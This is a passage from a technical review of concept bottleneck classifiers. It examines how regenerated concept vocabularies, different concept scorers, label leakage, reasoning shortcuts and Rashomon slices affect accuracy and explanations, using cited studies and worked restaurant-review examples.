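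Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) later repeated the generation step more often in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used GPT-3.5 with much the same prompts and filters to generate five vocabularies for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. They treated two concepts as the same if their sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75. The average overlap between two lists was 0.48, measured as the number of matched concept pairs divided by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists together. For lists of equal length, this means about 65% of the concepts in one have a counterpart in the other. The vocabulary they use for training on CIFAR-100 has 892 concepts, so at that length over 300 would have no counterpart. This experiment compares only the lists, not the accuracy or weights of classifiers trained on them.

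In *Concepts in Motion*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) tested MoTIF, a concept-based classifier for video, with different lists of concepts. They asked GPT-5 five times for more than 100 concepts for videos of people making breakfast, and repeated this for three other datasets. The breakfast lists range from 128 to 223 concepts. One consists of single words such as "bacon" and "whisk", while the others consist mostly of short phrases such as "flip bacon" and "whisk eggs". According to the paper, which shows the spread in a chart, the choice of list affected accuracy "only moderately". The paper does not compare the weights in this experiment.

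Another test in the same paper compared a version of MoTIF trained only on concepts for objects with one trained only on concepts for actions. Their explanations are almost guaranteed to differ, because on the breakfast videos the first can explain a prediction only by what is in the kitchen, and the second only by what the person is doing. With one of the two image encoders tested, accuracy on these videos was 70.9% with objects and 71.0% with actions. On UCF101, a set of sports and everyday activities, it was 94.5% and 95.0%.

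### Deciding whether two lists share a concept

Like concept coverage, an overlap of 0.48 depends on the matching rule. Shi and colleagues' filter removes a concept from a list only if its similarity to another concept in the list exceeds 0.9, whereas their matching rule counts concepts in different lists as the same above 0.75. Two concepts with a similarity of 0.8 can therefore be separate entries in one list but count as the same concept when they appear in different lists. (The filter uses a slightly different measure of similarity, so the two thresholds are not exactly comparable.)

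The order of matching also matters. Shi and colleagues match concepts greedily, which normally means repeatedly pairing the two most similar concepts that remain. In this invented example, the rows come from one list and the columns from another.

| | "pricey drinks" | "overpriced" |
|---|---|---|
| "expensive wine" | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| "good cocktails" | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Greedy matching pairs "expensive wine" with "pricey drinks". That leaves "good cocktails" and "overpriced", which are too different to match, so the overlap is one pair out of three distinct concepts. *Hungarian matching* finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs "expensive wine" with "overpriced" and "good cocktails" with "pricey drinks", for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for greedy matching. Both pairs clear the threshold of 0.75, so the overlap is complete, although a reader would be unlikely to accept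 the second pair as a match.

A cosine similarity also has no fixed meaning across embedding models. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, therefore derive their threshold from the data. They match two lists with the Hungarian method and accept a match only if its similarity is above the 95th percentile for all the pairs the method rejected, since those pairs mostly describe different things. With their embedding model, the threshold was 0.406, far below 0.75.

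They also check the scores, because a concept can have a matching name but measure something different. To do this, they wrote 200 synthetic job application letters with 16 relevant properties planted in them, such as years of experience and open-source work. A generated concept *tracks* a property if its scores have an absolute correlation above 0.4 with the planted values.

GPT-5.4 read all the letters and proposed 21 concepts, which tracked 13 of the 16 properties. Arnaudo and colleagues' own method, which prompts a model to describe how pairs of letters differ and combines the answers statistically, also produced 21 concepts, but these tracked all 16. Scoring the first list repeatedly with varied prompts and averaging the results still left three properties untracked, so the problem was the list rather than the scoring. A third approach merged proposals from several model calls, each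 of which read a sample of the letters. The resulting list tracked 12 properties, but only 11 of them through the concept with the matching name, so comparing names alone would have missed one.

An analyst comparing two vocabularies for restaurant reviews can do both checks with little extra work if both scorers have already scored the same reviews. The correlations can also be used to identify opposite concepts. "Overpriced" and "good value" may have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject, but their scores would be negatively correlated.

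### Changing the list in text classifiers

For text, the most informative comparison so far is another experiment by Arnaudo and colleagues. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task is to predict which of two replies changed the poster's mind. The researchers made three vocabularies: one from pairwise comparisons of 300 exchanges, one from showing GPT-5.4 a sample of exchanges, and one from giving GPT-5.4 only a short description of the task. They also tested a subset of the first vocabulary that passed a statistical check of how reliably its scores could be estimated. A smaller model scored every text from 0 to 10 on every concept, and logistic regression with a lasso penalty made the prediction from these scores. The table gives the accuracy on 800 held-out pairs of replies.

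| Vocabulary | Concepts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 29 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| Reliable subset of these | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| Task description only | 16 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| Sample of exchanges | 42 | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3% |
| Length of the reply, no concepts | 1 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |

A list that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any of the exchanges was 1.4 points less accurate than the best vocabulary, a difference of 11 out of 800 pairs of replies. With so few pairs, the intervals are too wide to show that the lists are equally good. A bad vocabulary would also be hard to detect on this task, because reply length alone gets 59.3% and the best method in the paper, with 3,205 hand-made features, gets 63.8%.

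This comparison covers accuracy but not weights. The paper reports how often the persuasive reply scored higher on each concept in the vocabulary from pairwise comparisons. Concepts about evidence and cases had stronger positive associations with persuasion than concepts about tone. Each figure describes one concept on its own, so the figures do not show how the regression divided weight among the concepts.

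*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compares an initial vocabulary with one that a model has revised. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no concepts and scores each text on them, and a logistic regression predicts the label. The system then shows the model the classifier's errors, each concept's weight and the accuracy lost by removing it. The model keeps the useful concepts and replaces the others, for up to 15 rounds.

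On AG News, accuracy was 82.7% with the initial list and 81.3% with the evolved one, which kept only one of the ten original concepts. This is weak evidence that the vocabulary can change almost completely with little loss of accuracy. Each figure is an average over three test sets of 100 articles, so the gap is about four of 300 decisions. The paper also states that the search never improved on the initial AG News list, which is hard to reconcile with nine new concepts. The evolved list may be the last one the system tried, not one it accepted.

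Butler and colleagues publish average absolute weights only for the evolved lists. On AG News, the largest are 0.85 for sports terminology, 0.62 for financial terms and 0.58 for company names. Without weights for the initial list, readers cannot tell whether the first classifier also relied mostly on sports terminology.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* classifies hate speech and replies to it using adjectives that social scientists chose. A language model estimates how well each adjective describes a comment. One version of the classifier adds a penalty that pushes it to rely on a small set of highly discriminative adjectives. Averaged over five datasets, the macro-F1 score (which gives every class equal importance) was 0.685 without the penalty and 0.676 with it. These scores do not show which adjectives the two versions relied on.

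Many words in the vocabulary could substitute for one another. On 100 offensive German comments, the ten adjectives with the highest scores included the German words for pejorative, derogatory, degrading, devaluing and slanderous, and two that translate as defamatory. If one classifier explained a decision with "derogatory" and another with "degrading", a moderator would probably treat the comment the same way. Replacing "derogatory" with "prejudiced", which was also in the top ten, would matter more, because a platform may have separate rules for insults and prejudice.

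All three text studies compare vocabularies by predictive performance, so the direct evidence that regenerating a vocabulary changes the weights at the same accuracy comes mainly from two ImageNet photographs. For text, the evidence comes from the concept lists themselves and the mathematics of linear classifiers.

### Why accuracy can survive a new list

With two classes, a second vocabulary can do as well as the first if its scores reproduce the first classifier's logit, even if they don't reproduce the first vocabulary's individual concepts.

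Let s be the scores on the first vocabulary, t the scores on the second, and z = w·s the logit of the first classifier, leaving out the intercept. Regress z on t, and let R² be the share of the variance in z that this regression explains. If the second vocabulary has no extra information about the label, replacing z with its best imitation raises the log-loss by about

½ × h × (1 − R²) × Var(z)

where h is again the typical value of p(1 − p). With h = 0.2 and a logit whose standard deviation is 1, an R² of 0.90 raises the loss by 0.01. A second vocabulary can therefore miss a tenth of the variance in the first classifier's logit and still be within a tolerance of 0.01. If its concepts do carry extra information, it can afford to miss more.

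Only the differences between the classes' logits affect the prediction, so a task with C classes needs at most C − 1 directions. AG News has four categories, so it needs at most three directions, and a vocabulary of ten concepts contains many different sets of three.

The two vocabularies can agree on this direction even when none of their concepts match. Suppose the first vocabulary has food and service, with uncorrelated standardised scores and a weight of 1 each. The second has "a pleasant evening", which is the sum of the food and service scores divided by √2, and "food better than the service", which is their difference divided by √2. Then

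z = food + service = 1.41 × (a pleasant evening) + 0 × (food better than the service)

The two classifiers give the same probability for every review. But each concept in one list has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with each concept in the other, so the lists would share no concepts under a rule that requires 0.75. For a review that scores +1 on food and −1 on service, the explanation from the first classifier contains two strong reasons that cancel out, while the explanation from the second contains none, because the review scores zero on the evening and the other concept has no weight.

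More generally, if t = Ms for some invertible matrix M, the weights on the new concepts are (M⁻¹)ᵀw. Any such change of vocabulary changes the weights without changing the predictions. However, very few matrices produce concepts that a person could name.

The ChangeMyView experiment fits this account. Arnaudo and colleagues measured how many separate dimensions each list covers with the *participation ratio*,

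(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the concept scores. Sixteen uncorrelated concepts would have a ratio of 16, and 16 copies of one concept would have a ratio of 1. With the 0-to-10 scores, 16 concepts from the pairwise comparisons had a ratio of between six and seven, while the 16 from the task description alone had a ratio of about four. The first list measures considerably more about the texts, but most of the extra detail seems to have little to do with persuasion, since accuracy rises by only about a point.

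Measuring overlap by predictions avoids the problems of matching concept names. An analyst can regress each classifier's logit on the other vocabulary's scores and report both R² values on held-out texts. In the restaurant example, both are 1. If both are high but few concept names match, the vocabularies divide roughly the same predictive information in different ways. If both are low, equally accurate classifiers are probably using different evidence, and they will disagree on more texts.

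### Do the names matter at all?

If accuracy requires only the right directions, meaningless phrases might provide them. One can test this by replacing the vocabulary with the same number of random phrases and retraining with the same scorer and final-layer penalty.

For some designs the outcome is predictable. Shi and colleagues explain how a classifier can keep its accuracy even with a random concept layer. Let φ(x) be the features of the underlying neural network, W the weights of an ordinary classifier on those features, and W_C the matrix that turns the features into concept scores. If there are at least as many concepts as features and W_C has full column rank, the final layer can undo it:

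W_F = W W_C⁺, so that W_F W_C φ(x) = W φ(x)

where W_C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_C. A random matrix almost always has full rank. The ImageNet classifier in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* has 2,048 features and about 4,500 concepts, so without a sparsity penalty almost any list of that length could reproduce the original network. Its accuracy says very little about whether the concepts mean what their names say.

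A random list with fewer concepts than features captures only part of the information. If the network has d uncorrelated features with equal variance, K random directions capture on average K/d of the variance in any logit. For 768 features, a common size for BERT-type models, ten random directions capture 1.3% and 476 capture 62%. Real features are strongly correlated, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a random baseline is much harder to beat when the vocabulary is long.

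Yan and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on eight image datasets in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. Large sets of attributes written by a language model performed almost the same as random words. The choice of words mattered more in small sets. On a dataset of 200 bird species, 32 carefully selected attributes came close to the accuracy of thousands.

In text classifiers, the result should depend on how concepts are scored. If a score is the similarity between a text's embedding and a concept's embedding, every phrase supplies a direction in the embedding space, even an irrelevant one such as "a submarine" for restaurant reviews. Reviews differ slightly in their similarity to "a submarine", and with enough such phrases the final layer can reconstruct most of the embedding. If a language model instead answers "Does the review mention a submarine?",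 the score is zero for nearly every review and the concept is useless. The accuracy of a vocabulary of ten yes/no concepts, such as Butler and colleagues', therefore depends much more on what the concepts mean.

CB-LLM is a special case because its correction step uses the labels. If someone assigned random phrases to the classes, each phrase would still have a training score of zero outside its own class and often a positive score within it, so the concept layer would learn to recognise the class whatever the phrase meant. Random phrases would probably reduce such a classifier's accuracy only slightly.

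Class names in the vocabulary can also keep accuracy stable without making the explanations informative. Knab and colleagues found that on HMDB51, a set of film clips of human actions, the top concept in MoTIF's explanations was nearly the name of a class 77% or 90% of the time, depending on the image encoder. Two regenerated lists that both contain "ride a bicycle" will classify cycling videos about equally well, whatever else they contain.

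### Concepts learned from a network's activations

Some systems take their concepts from inside a neural network instead of asking a language model to list them. A *sparse autoencoder* learns many directions, called features, and approximates the network's internal activations on any text by adding up a few of them. A person or a language model then looks at the texts that activate each feature most and names the feature. One might expect this list to be more reproducible than one a chatbot writes, because it comes from the network itself.

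In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data and changed only the random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. An older design with a lasso-style penalty was more stable across seeds than the newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active.

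A classifier can nevertheless work equally well with either set. Suppose the activations on a text are a, and an autoencoder with a matrix of directions D and feature scores f reconstructs them as a ≈ Df. A linear classifier with weights u on the activations then has the logit

u·a ≈ u·(Df) = (Dᵀu)·f

Each feature's weight is the inner product of its direction with u. A second autoencoder with directions D′ and scores f′ approximates the same logit as (D′ᵀu)·f′. If both autoencoders reconstruct the activations well, the two classifiers make nearly the same predictions, although a feature with a large weight in one may have no counterpart in the other.

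The subspace that the features span is therefore more reproducible than the features themselves, but this is almost guaranteed for the full set. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations at each such point in the network, and 131,000 directions can easily span all 4,096 dimensions, whatever the seed. Comparing subspaces becomes informative for the small set of features that a sparse final layer keeps. If two seeds lead to ten features each, the analyst can regress one classifier's logit on the other's ten scores, as with lists written by a language model. A high R² would mean that the two sets contain the same predictive information, even if their features have different names.

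### When the new list is worse

Many changes of vocabulary lower accuracy enough that the resulting classifiers do not belong in the same Rashomon set at a tolerance of one or two percentage points. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* compares GPT-3's concepts with concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations between words.

| Image dataset | GPT-3 concepts | ConceptNet concepts |
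|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 86.30% |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 71.52% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.68% | 42.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 63.62% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 74.31% | 2.19% |

The two sources are interchangeable for ten everyday classes but not at all for birds. ConceptNet handles common single words well but provides nothing for a name like "Groove billed Ani", so the resulting vocabulary evidently lacks most of the directions that separate bird species.

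Short lists also reduce accuracy. Knab and colleagues varied how strictly MoTIF removes similar concepts from its breakfast vocabulary. With one image encoder, accuracy was 55.1% with 258 concepts, 51.5% with 88 and 39.5% with 24. Changing the size of the model that proposed the concepts gave lists of 258 to 338 concepts and accuracies between 54.5% and 55.2%. Once a list is long enough, which model proposed the concepts seems to affect accuracy less than length does for shorter lists.

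Accuracy can depend on the kind of concept as well as the number. In Something-Something V2, a video dataset, the labels depend on what happens to the objects in a clip, as in "putting something onto something". A list of 60 nouns, which describe the objects, gave 18.0% accuracy, while 135 verbs gave 24.4% and 104 phrases combining nouns and verbs gave 22.1%. The original list of 284 concepts reached 30.0%, and a pooled list of 391 reached 29.8%.

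On text, Butler and colleagues found the largest gap on GoEmotions, a set of online comments sorted into seven emotions, where the initial list had an accuracy of 34.7% and the evolved list 41.0%. The evolved list replaced general signals such as exclamation marks, which occur with many emotions, with narrower ones such as concrete threats. On credit records written out as text, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 69.0%. Neither gap is firmly established, because each split had only 100 test items and the initial lists' accuracy had a standard deviation of about six points between splits.

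Arnaudo and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared lists of the same length on the same pairs of replies. Averaged over random subsets of each size, concepts from the sample of exchanges were 3.6 points less accurate than those from the reliable subset (95% interval 1.8 to 5.4). The concepts from the sample covered about as many separate dimensions of the texts, so they apparently measured things that had little to do with persuasion.

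A vocabulary can also be sufficient for one set of labels but inadequate for another. In the hate-speech study, a second classifier uses a neural network's representation of the comment alongside the adjectives. This raised the average macro-F1 score across the five datasets only from 0.685 to 0.696. The score fell slightly on three datasets but rose from 0.630 to 0.714 on CONAN, where the task is to distinguish types of reply to hate speech. The adjectives describe a comment's tone and attitude, which is probably not enough to distinguish a reply that presents facts from one that points out hypocrisy.

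## Same vocabulary, different concept scorers

Classifiers that use the same list of concepts can still measure each concept differently. An invented review reads: "We waited 40 minutes to order, but our waitress was lovely and the lamb was worth it." One scorer rates "good service" by how the staff behave and gives it +1. Another rates it by speed and gives it −1. Restaurant classifier A has weights of 1.0 for food and 0.8 for service, and an intercept of 0.2. If food scores +1, the first service scorer leads to a logit of 2.0 and an 88% probability of a recommendation. The second leads to a logit of 0.4 and a probability of 60%. Both versions predict a recommendation, but service counts in favour of it in the first explanation and against it in the second. Neither scorer is clearly wrong, and a person might have given the service a 0 for a mixed opinion.

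This example used the same weights for both scorers. Normally each scorer has its own final layer, fitted to its output, so the weights differ too.

### Equal accuracy on the concepts

Two scorers can agree equally well with human judgment but much less with each other. If both have a correlation of r with human scores, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1, and it is r² if their errors are unrelated. On the median restaurant concept, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores. Two scorers that accurate would have a correlation of 0.66 with each other if their errors were unrelated, and it could be as low as 0.31. On the median fake-news concept, GPT-4's correlation with human scores was 0.32, so two such scorers with unrelated errors would have a correlation of 0.10.

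These differences affect the weights even if every score is free of label information. Suppose a star rating is the sum of food and service, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The first scorer measures food exactly but service with random noise, so its service scores have a correlation of 0.84 with the truth. The second is exact on service and equally noisy on food. With standardised scores, linear regression gives these weights:

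| | Weight of food | Weight of service | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer | 1.18 | 0.76 | 91% |
| Second scorer | 0.76 | 1.18 | 91% |

The two scorers have the same average accuracy on the concepts and predict the rating equally well, but they lead to opposite rankings of food and service. A noisy score loses weight, and some of that weight moves to the correlated concept that the scorer measures better. Collecting more reviews would not change this.

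### Scores that carry the label

Leakage is a second way for scorers to differ. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains why ordinary training permits it. The concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept, but nothing penalises the score for also containing other information. In the worst case, the internal representation of one concept could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. The label loss makes leakage more likely, because the listed concepts rarely determine the label completely and any extra information about the label helps predict it.

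A concept's accuracy does not show whether its scores leak. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews describe good service. Of these, 70% recommend the restaurant, compared with 30% of the others. Two scorers each get service wrong on 100 reviews. One makes its mistakes at random. The other relies partly on the reviewer's overall tone, so all its mistakes are either scoring service as good in reviews that recommend the restaurant or scoring it as bad in reviews that don't.

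| Scorer | Accuracy on the concept | Label accuracy from service alone | Weight of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 70% | 1.69 |
| Random errors | 90% | 66% | 1.33 |
| Errors that follow the label | 90% | 80% | 2.77 |

The third scorer predicts recommendations better than a perfect scorer would, and service gets more than twice the weight it gets when scoring errors are random. The gap in label accuracy would usually be smaller in a classifier with more concepts, because the other concepts carry much of the same information about tone.

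Scores between 0 and 1 allow leakage even if every concept is correct after rounding. Suppose "good service" and "polite staff" always occur together. The politeness score is 0.90 when both are present and 0.10 when both are absent. The service score is 0.05 higher than the politeness score if the reviewer recommends the restaurant and 0.05 lower if not. Both scores round to the correct value on every review. But a final layer with weights of +100 for service and −100 for politeness has a logit of +5 for every recommendation and −5 for every other review. When both concepts are present in a favourable review, the explanation would list contributions of +95 from service and −90 from politeness, which don't reflect how either concept affects whether a reviewer recommends a restaurant.

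Joint training can encourage leakage, because it minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = L_Y + λL_C

L_Y is the label loss, L_C is the concept loss and λ sets the weight of L_C relative to L_Y. Since L_C is often an average over concepts, getting one concept wrong in a long vocabulary adds little to the total loss. With 85 concepts and λ = 1, suppose the probability that the scorer gives to the correct answer on "good service" drops from 0.90 to 0.38 on every text. The scorer is then wrong about service every time, but the concept loss rises by only 0.01. If the distorted score lowers the label loss by more than that, the total loss falls and training favours the distortion.

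Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by comparing predicted scores with human concept labels. They sort the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the task label, weakest first. They then train pairs of linear classifiers, one on human labels and one on predicted scores, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. Concepts that have little to do with the task should be poor predictors, so if the predicted scores do better than the human labels, they must contain extra information about the task. The leakage score is the average advantage of the predicted scores, rescaled to a maximum of 1.

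### Audits of where the accuracy comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the standard image benchmark for these models, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. When they trained classifiers directly on human annotations of each photograph, the best one reached 37.5% accuracy, while the reported accuracy for widely used concept-based classifiers is over 70%. The named concepts alone do not explain the reported accuracy, although 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, since a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and an image model may detect differences of degree that yes/no labels miss.

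The training labels are part of the explanation. The usual version of the dataset takes a majority vote within each species and assigns the result to every photograph of that species, even if the relevant part of the bird is out of view. These labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network that recognises the species can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy without detecting any of the named features.

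Saralajew and colleagues then restricted a network to small patches of each image, so that it could no longer use the whole bird to score a beak. The accuracy with which they could predict species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Training the scorer jointly with the species labels raised this accuracy again but made the concept scores less accurate. Even with small patches, the scorer used the bird's head as a proxy for concepts about its body, wings and tail.

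CB-LLM raises the same concern for text, because its label-based correction step rewards a concept layer for recognising the class. Sun and colleagues added that step because the uncorrected scores are only as correct as the sentence embedding model that produces them. Another test in the bird study hid the relevant part of the bird, and an analyst could adapt that test to check a text scorer. If deleting every sentence about service barely changes the "good service" score, the score depends on something else.

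Debole and colleagues isolated the effect of the annotator by keeping the experts' vocabulary and comparing the experts' labels with those of vision-language models, which match images to text or describe them in words. On three image datasets, the models' labels could differ appreciably from the experts', depending on the task. Concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with the other measures of concept quality, including leakage.

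The type of error matters as well as the number of errors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that an annotating model's random mistakes can cancel out when a scorer learns from many examples, but consistent mistakes, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, pass into the scorer. The paper analyses images, but a language model that marks every enthusiastic review as describing good service makes the same kind of mistake. For such an annotator, testing whether errors depend on the label is more informative than reporting only the error rate.

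### When the labels determine the concepts

Even without concept labels, task labels might determine what each concept means. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, work out when this happens. They treat a classifier as a function α, which maps an input's true concepts g to the scorer's concept values, followed by a function β, which maps those values to a label. Task labels constrain only β(α(g)), and only for combinations of concepts that occur in the training data.

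In their terms, a classifier has the *intended semantics* if each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from changes in their order or in how their values are coded, and the final layer undoes those changes. A classifier that fits the data perfectly without the intended semantics is a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

A small example shows how common shortcuts can be. Suppose a dataset contains reviews that praise a restaurant's food, its service, both or neither, and reviewers recommend the restaurant if they praise at least one of the two. With two yes/no concepts, no randomness and a linear final layer, 184 pairs of scorer and final layer label every review correctly. Only eight have the intended semantics. One of the other 176 scores "food" as 1 whenever a review praises the food or the service, and always scores "service" as 0. Its explanation of a review that praises only the service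 would attribute the recommendation to the food.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no such deterministic shortcuts, every classifier that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. If two combinations of concept values lead to different labels, mixing them never makes the final layer more confident than the better of the two.

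The first two assumptions are unrealistic for restaurant reviews, where people disagree about what a review implies and two reviewers with the same opinions may give different ratings. Even tasks that satisfy them can have many shortcuts. One of the paper's image tasks is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the classifier is given the correct final layer, and about 100,000 if it has to learn that layer.

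Supplying labels for every concept rules out a wrong α but does not determine β when two concepts are strongly correlated, because the final layer can then use either one. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the digit task by leaving every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one out of training. On pairs seen in training, all versions of the classifier had a label F1 score of at least 0.97. On the omitted pairs, the score was 0.01 without any concept labels and 0.40 with all of them. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the final layer directly on the true concepts, which stopped it from adapting to the scorer's mistakes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a review, likewise concludes that concept labels can produce accurate concepts without recovering the right final layer.

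Another remedy is to train one scorer for several tasks that use the same concepts. A scorer that confuses food with service might predict overall recommendations well but would poorly predict separate ratings for the kitchen and the staff.

### The Rashomon slice

The most direct search for equally accurate classifiers with different scorers is in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A *Rashomon slice* is a small group of models chosen from the Rashomon set to be as different from one another as possible. The models share a vocabulary, but each has its own scorer and final layer.

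The paper's definition of "equally good" covers both stages of the classifier. Its loss is L_Y + λL_C with λ = 1, where L_Y is here the share of wrong labels and L_C the share of wrong concept predictions. A model belongs to the set if its loss on validation data is at most ε = 0.03 above that of a reference model, the best of ten networks trained from different random seeds. Feng, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a tolerance of roughly 1.5 percentage points for each kind of accuracy. But the limit applies only to the sum, so a model with a label error two points lower than the reference model's could have a concept error five points higher. On a dataset with 85 concepts, a model in the set could reverse its predictions for two concepts on every image, since this adds at most 2.4 points to the concept error.

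To find the slice, they train M = 10 models together on the objective

min [ max_m L_Y(m) + λ max_m L_C(m) − (α/M) Σ_m D(m) ]

Each maximum is over the ten models, so training concentrates on whichever model currently has the worst label loss and whichever has the worst concept loss. This keeps all ten close to the tolerance. D(m) is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between model m's concept scores and those of the other nine on the same images, and α (unrelated to the function α above) sets the weight on diversity. Training uses cross-entropy losses because error rates do not change smoothly, and the error rates only determine membership.

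The diversity term can separate two models that agree on which concepts are present. Suppose one model's scores on three concepts are 4, 1 and −1 and another's are 1, 4 and −1, where a positive score means that the concept is present. Both sets of scores mark the first two concepts as present and the third as absent, but their cosine similarity is only 0.5. If both models weight each of the first two concepts at 1, the first model's explanation emphasises the first concept and the second model's emphasises the second.

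Training ten complete networks at once would take a lot of memory. All ten models therefore share one frozen image network, and each adds its own small adjustments, called *low-rank adapters*. For a weight matrix W in the shared network, model m uses

W + U_mV_m

where U_m has only r columns and V_m has only r rows. The rank r was 8, 16 or 32, depending on the dataset. Each model also has its own linear concept layer and final layer. During training, only one model at a time keeps its intermediate results in memory. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes with 85 human-labelled concepts, this took 2.8 GiB of memory, compared with 37.1 GiB for ten networks with different seeds. The cost is slower learning, with 176 passes through the data instead of 34.

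Feng, Zhang and colleagues compare the slice with three other ways of obtaining ten models. The first trains separate networks from different seeds. The second, dropout, switches off random parts of a single network at prediction time. The third, a diverse ensemble, trains ten final layers on one shared scorer. For each method, they use SHAP values over the whole dataset to find the ten most important concepts in every model within the tolerance, then count how many different concepts appear.

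| Image dataset | Slice | Random seeds | Dropout | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 59 | 43 | 19 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 61 | 36 | 14 | 19 |
| CUB (birds) | 63 | 51 | – | – |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 57 | 36 | – | – |
| CelebA (faces) | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |

A dash means that none of the method's models were within the tolerance. Ten random lists of ten from AwA2's 85 concepts would cover about 61 concepts, so the slice's lists overlap hardly more than random ones would. Ordinary retraining already covers 43, compared with ten if all the lists were identical. The diverse ensemble's lower count suggests that changing the scorer allows explanations that changing only the final layer does not. However, this comparison is confounded by the ensemble's training, which rewards different label predictions instead of different concept scores. The counts also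 omit models outside the tolerance, so a method with fewer qualifying models has fewer chances to add concepts.

On CelebA, every method with qualifying models scores 6 because the vocabulary has only six concepts, all of which appear in every top ten. The models still differ in their *equal-opportunity gap*, the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that a classifier correctly identifies. When the ten members predicted wavy hair, this gap between young people and others ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 at similar accuracy, which could matter to someone choosing a fairer member.

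Individual explanations also differ considerably. For the class "beaver", one model in the AwA2 slice relies mostly on the absence of concepts such as stripes and flying, while another combines "chewteeth" and "small" with the absence of a desert. A third depends mainly on the absence of "hands". All the concept predictions shown in these explanations are correct, so checking them against human labels would not distinguish the models.

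Feng, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether these differences affect predictions. They took eight concepts related to tigers, including "orange", "stripes" and "claws", and reversed the scores of five at a time. For the same five concepts, some models lost no accuracy on tigers and others lost up to 99.5%. The models' adapters were similar in the early layers of the network and diverged in the deeper ones, so the models may detect simple visual features similarly but combine them into different concept scores.

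Rewarding different scores might encourage each model to leak different information. To check this on AwA2, Feng, Zhang and colleagues measured *concept-task leakage*, the share of uncertainty about the label that a predicted concept removes, minus the share that the true concept removes, with negative values set to zero. In the earlier service example, the scorer whose errors follow the label would have a leakage of 0.16, and the one with random errors would have zero. Leakage averaged 0.157 in the slice and 0.184 in a control group trained with adapters but without the diversity term. Both groups leaked, although the diversity term evidently did not increase leakage.

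A larger α usually made the models more different but somewhat lowered their concept accuracy. On the bird dataset, high values risked pushing models outside the tolerance. Increasing the number of models on CIFAR-10 from 10 to 30 raised the loss slightly and made the models use concepts more similarly.

Combining the members is also useful. The slice's combined members were 92.0% accurate on the indigo bunting and 81.3% on the similar blue grosbeak, compared with 88.7% and 72.7% for networks with different seeds. In tests on beavers and a type of skin lesion, the system withheld a prediction when members disagreed and asked an expert about individual concepts. It answered more cases with fewer questions than a similar system built on one model, and it was more accurate on the cases it answered.

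All five datasets consist of images, but the method could apply to text because neither the objective nor the adapters depend on images. The objective produces the diversity, so the results show that very different scorers exist within the tolerance, not that ordinary training would return them. The random-seed column is a better guide to what ordinary training would return.

### Disagreement between text scorers

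The closest counterpart for text is CREDENCE, the system in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026). It attaches five concept scorers to one frozen language model. The scorers share a vocabulary but differ in details such as adapter rank and the amount of dropout in training. For each concept, the system reports the range of the five probabilities, from lowest to highest, and the final layer uses their average.

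These ranges show how much a contribution depends on the scorer. If the five probabilities for good service run from 0.3 to 0.8 and the weight is 0.8, the contribution of service lies between 0.24 and 0.64. CREDENCE adds up these limits across concepts to bound the logit. When a concept's weight is negative, the upper end of its range is used for the lower bound. The resulting range can be wider than the range of the five scorers' logits, because the extreme values for different concepts can come from different scorers.

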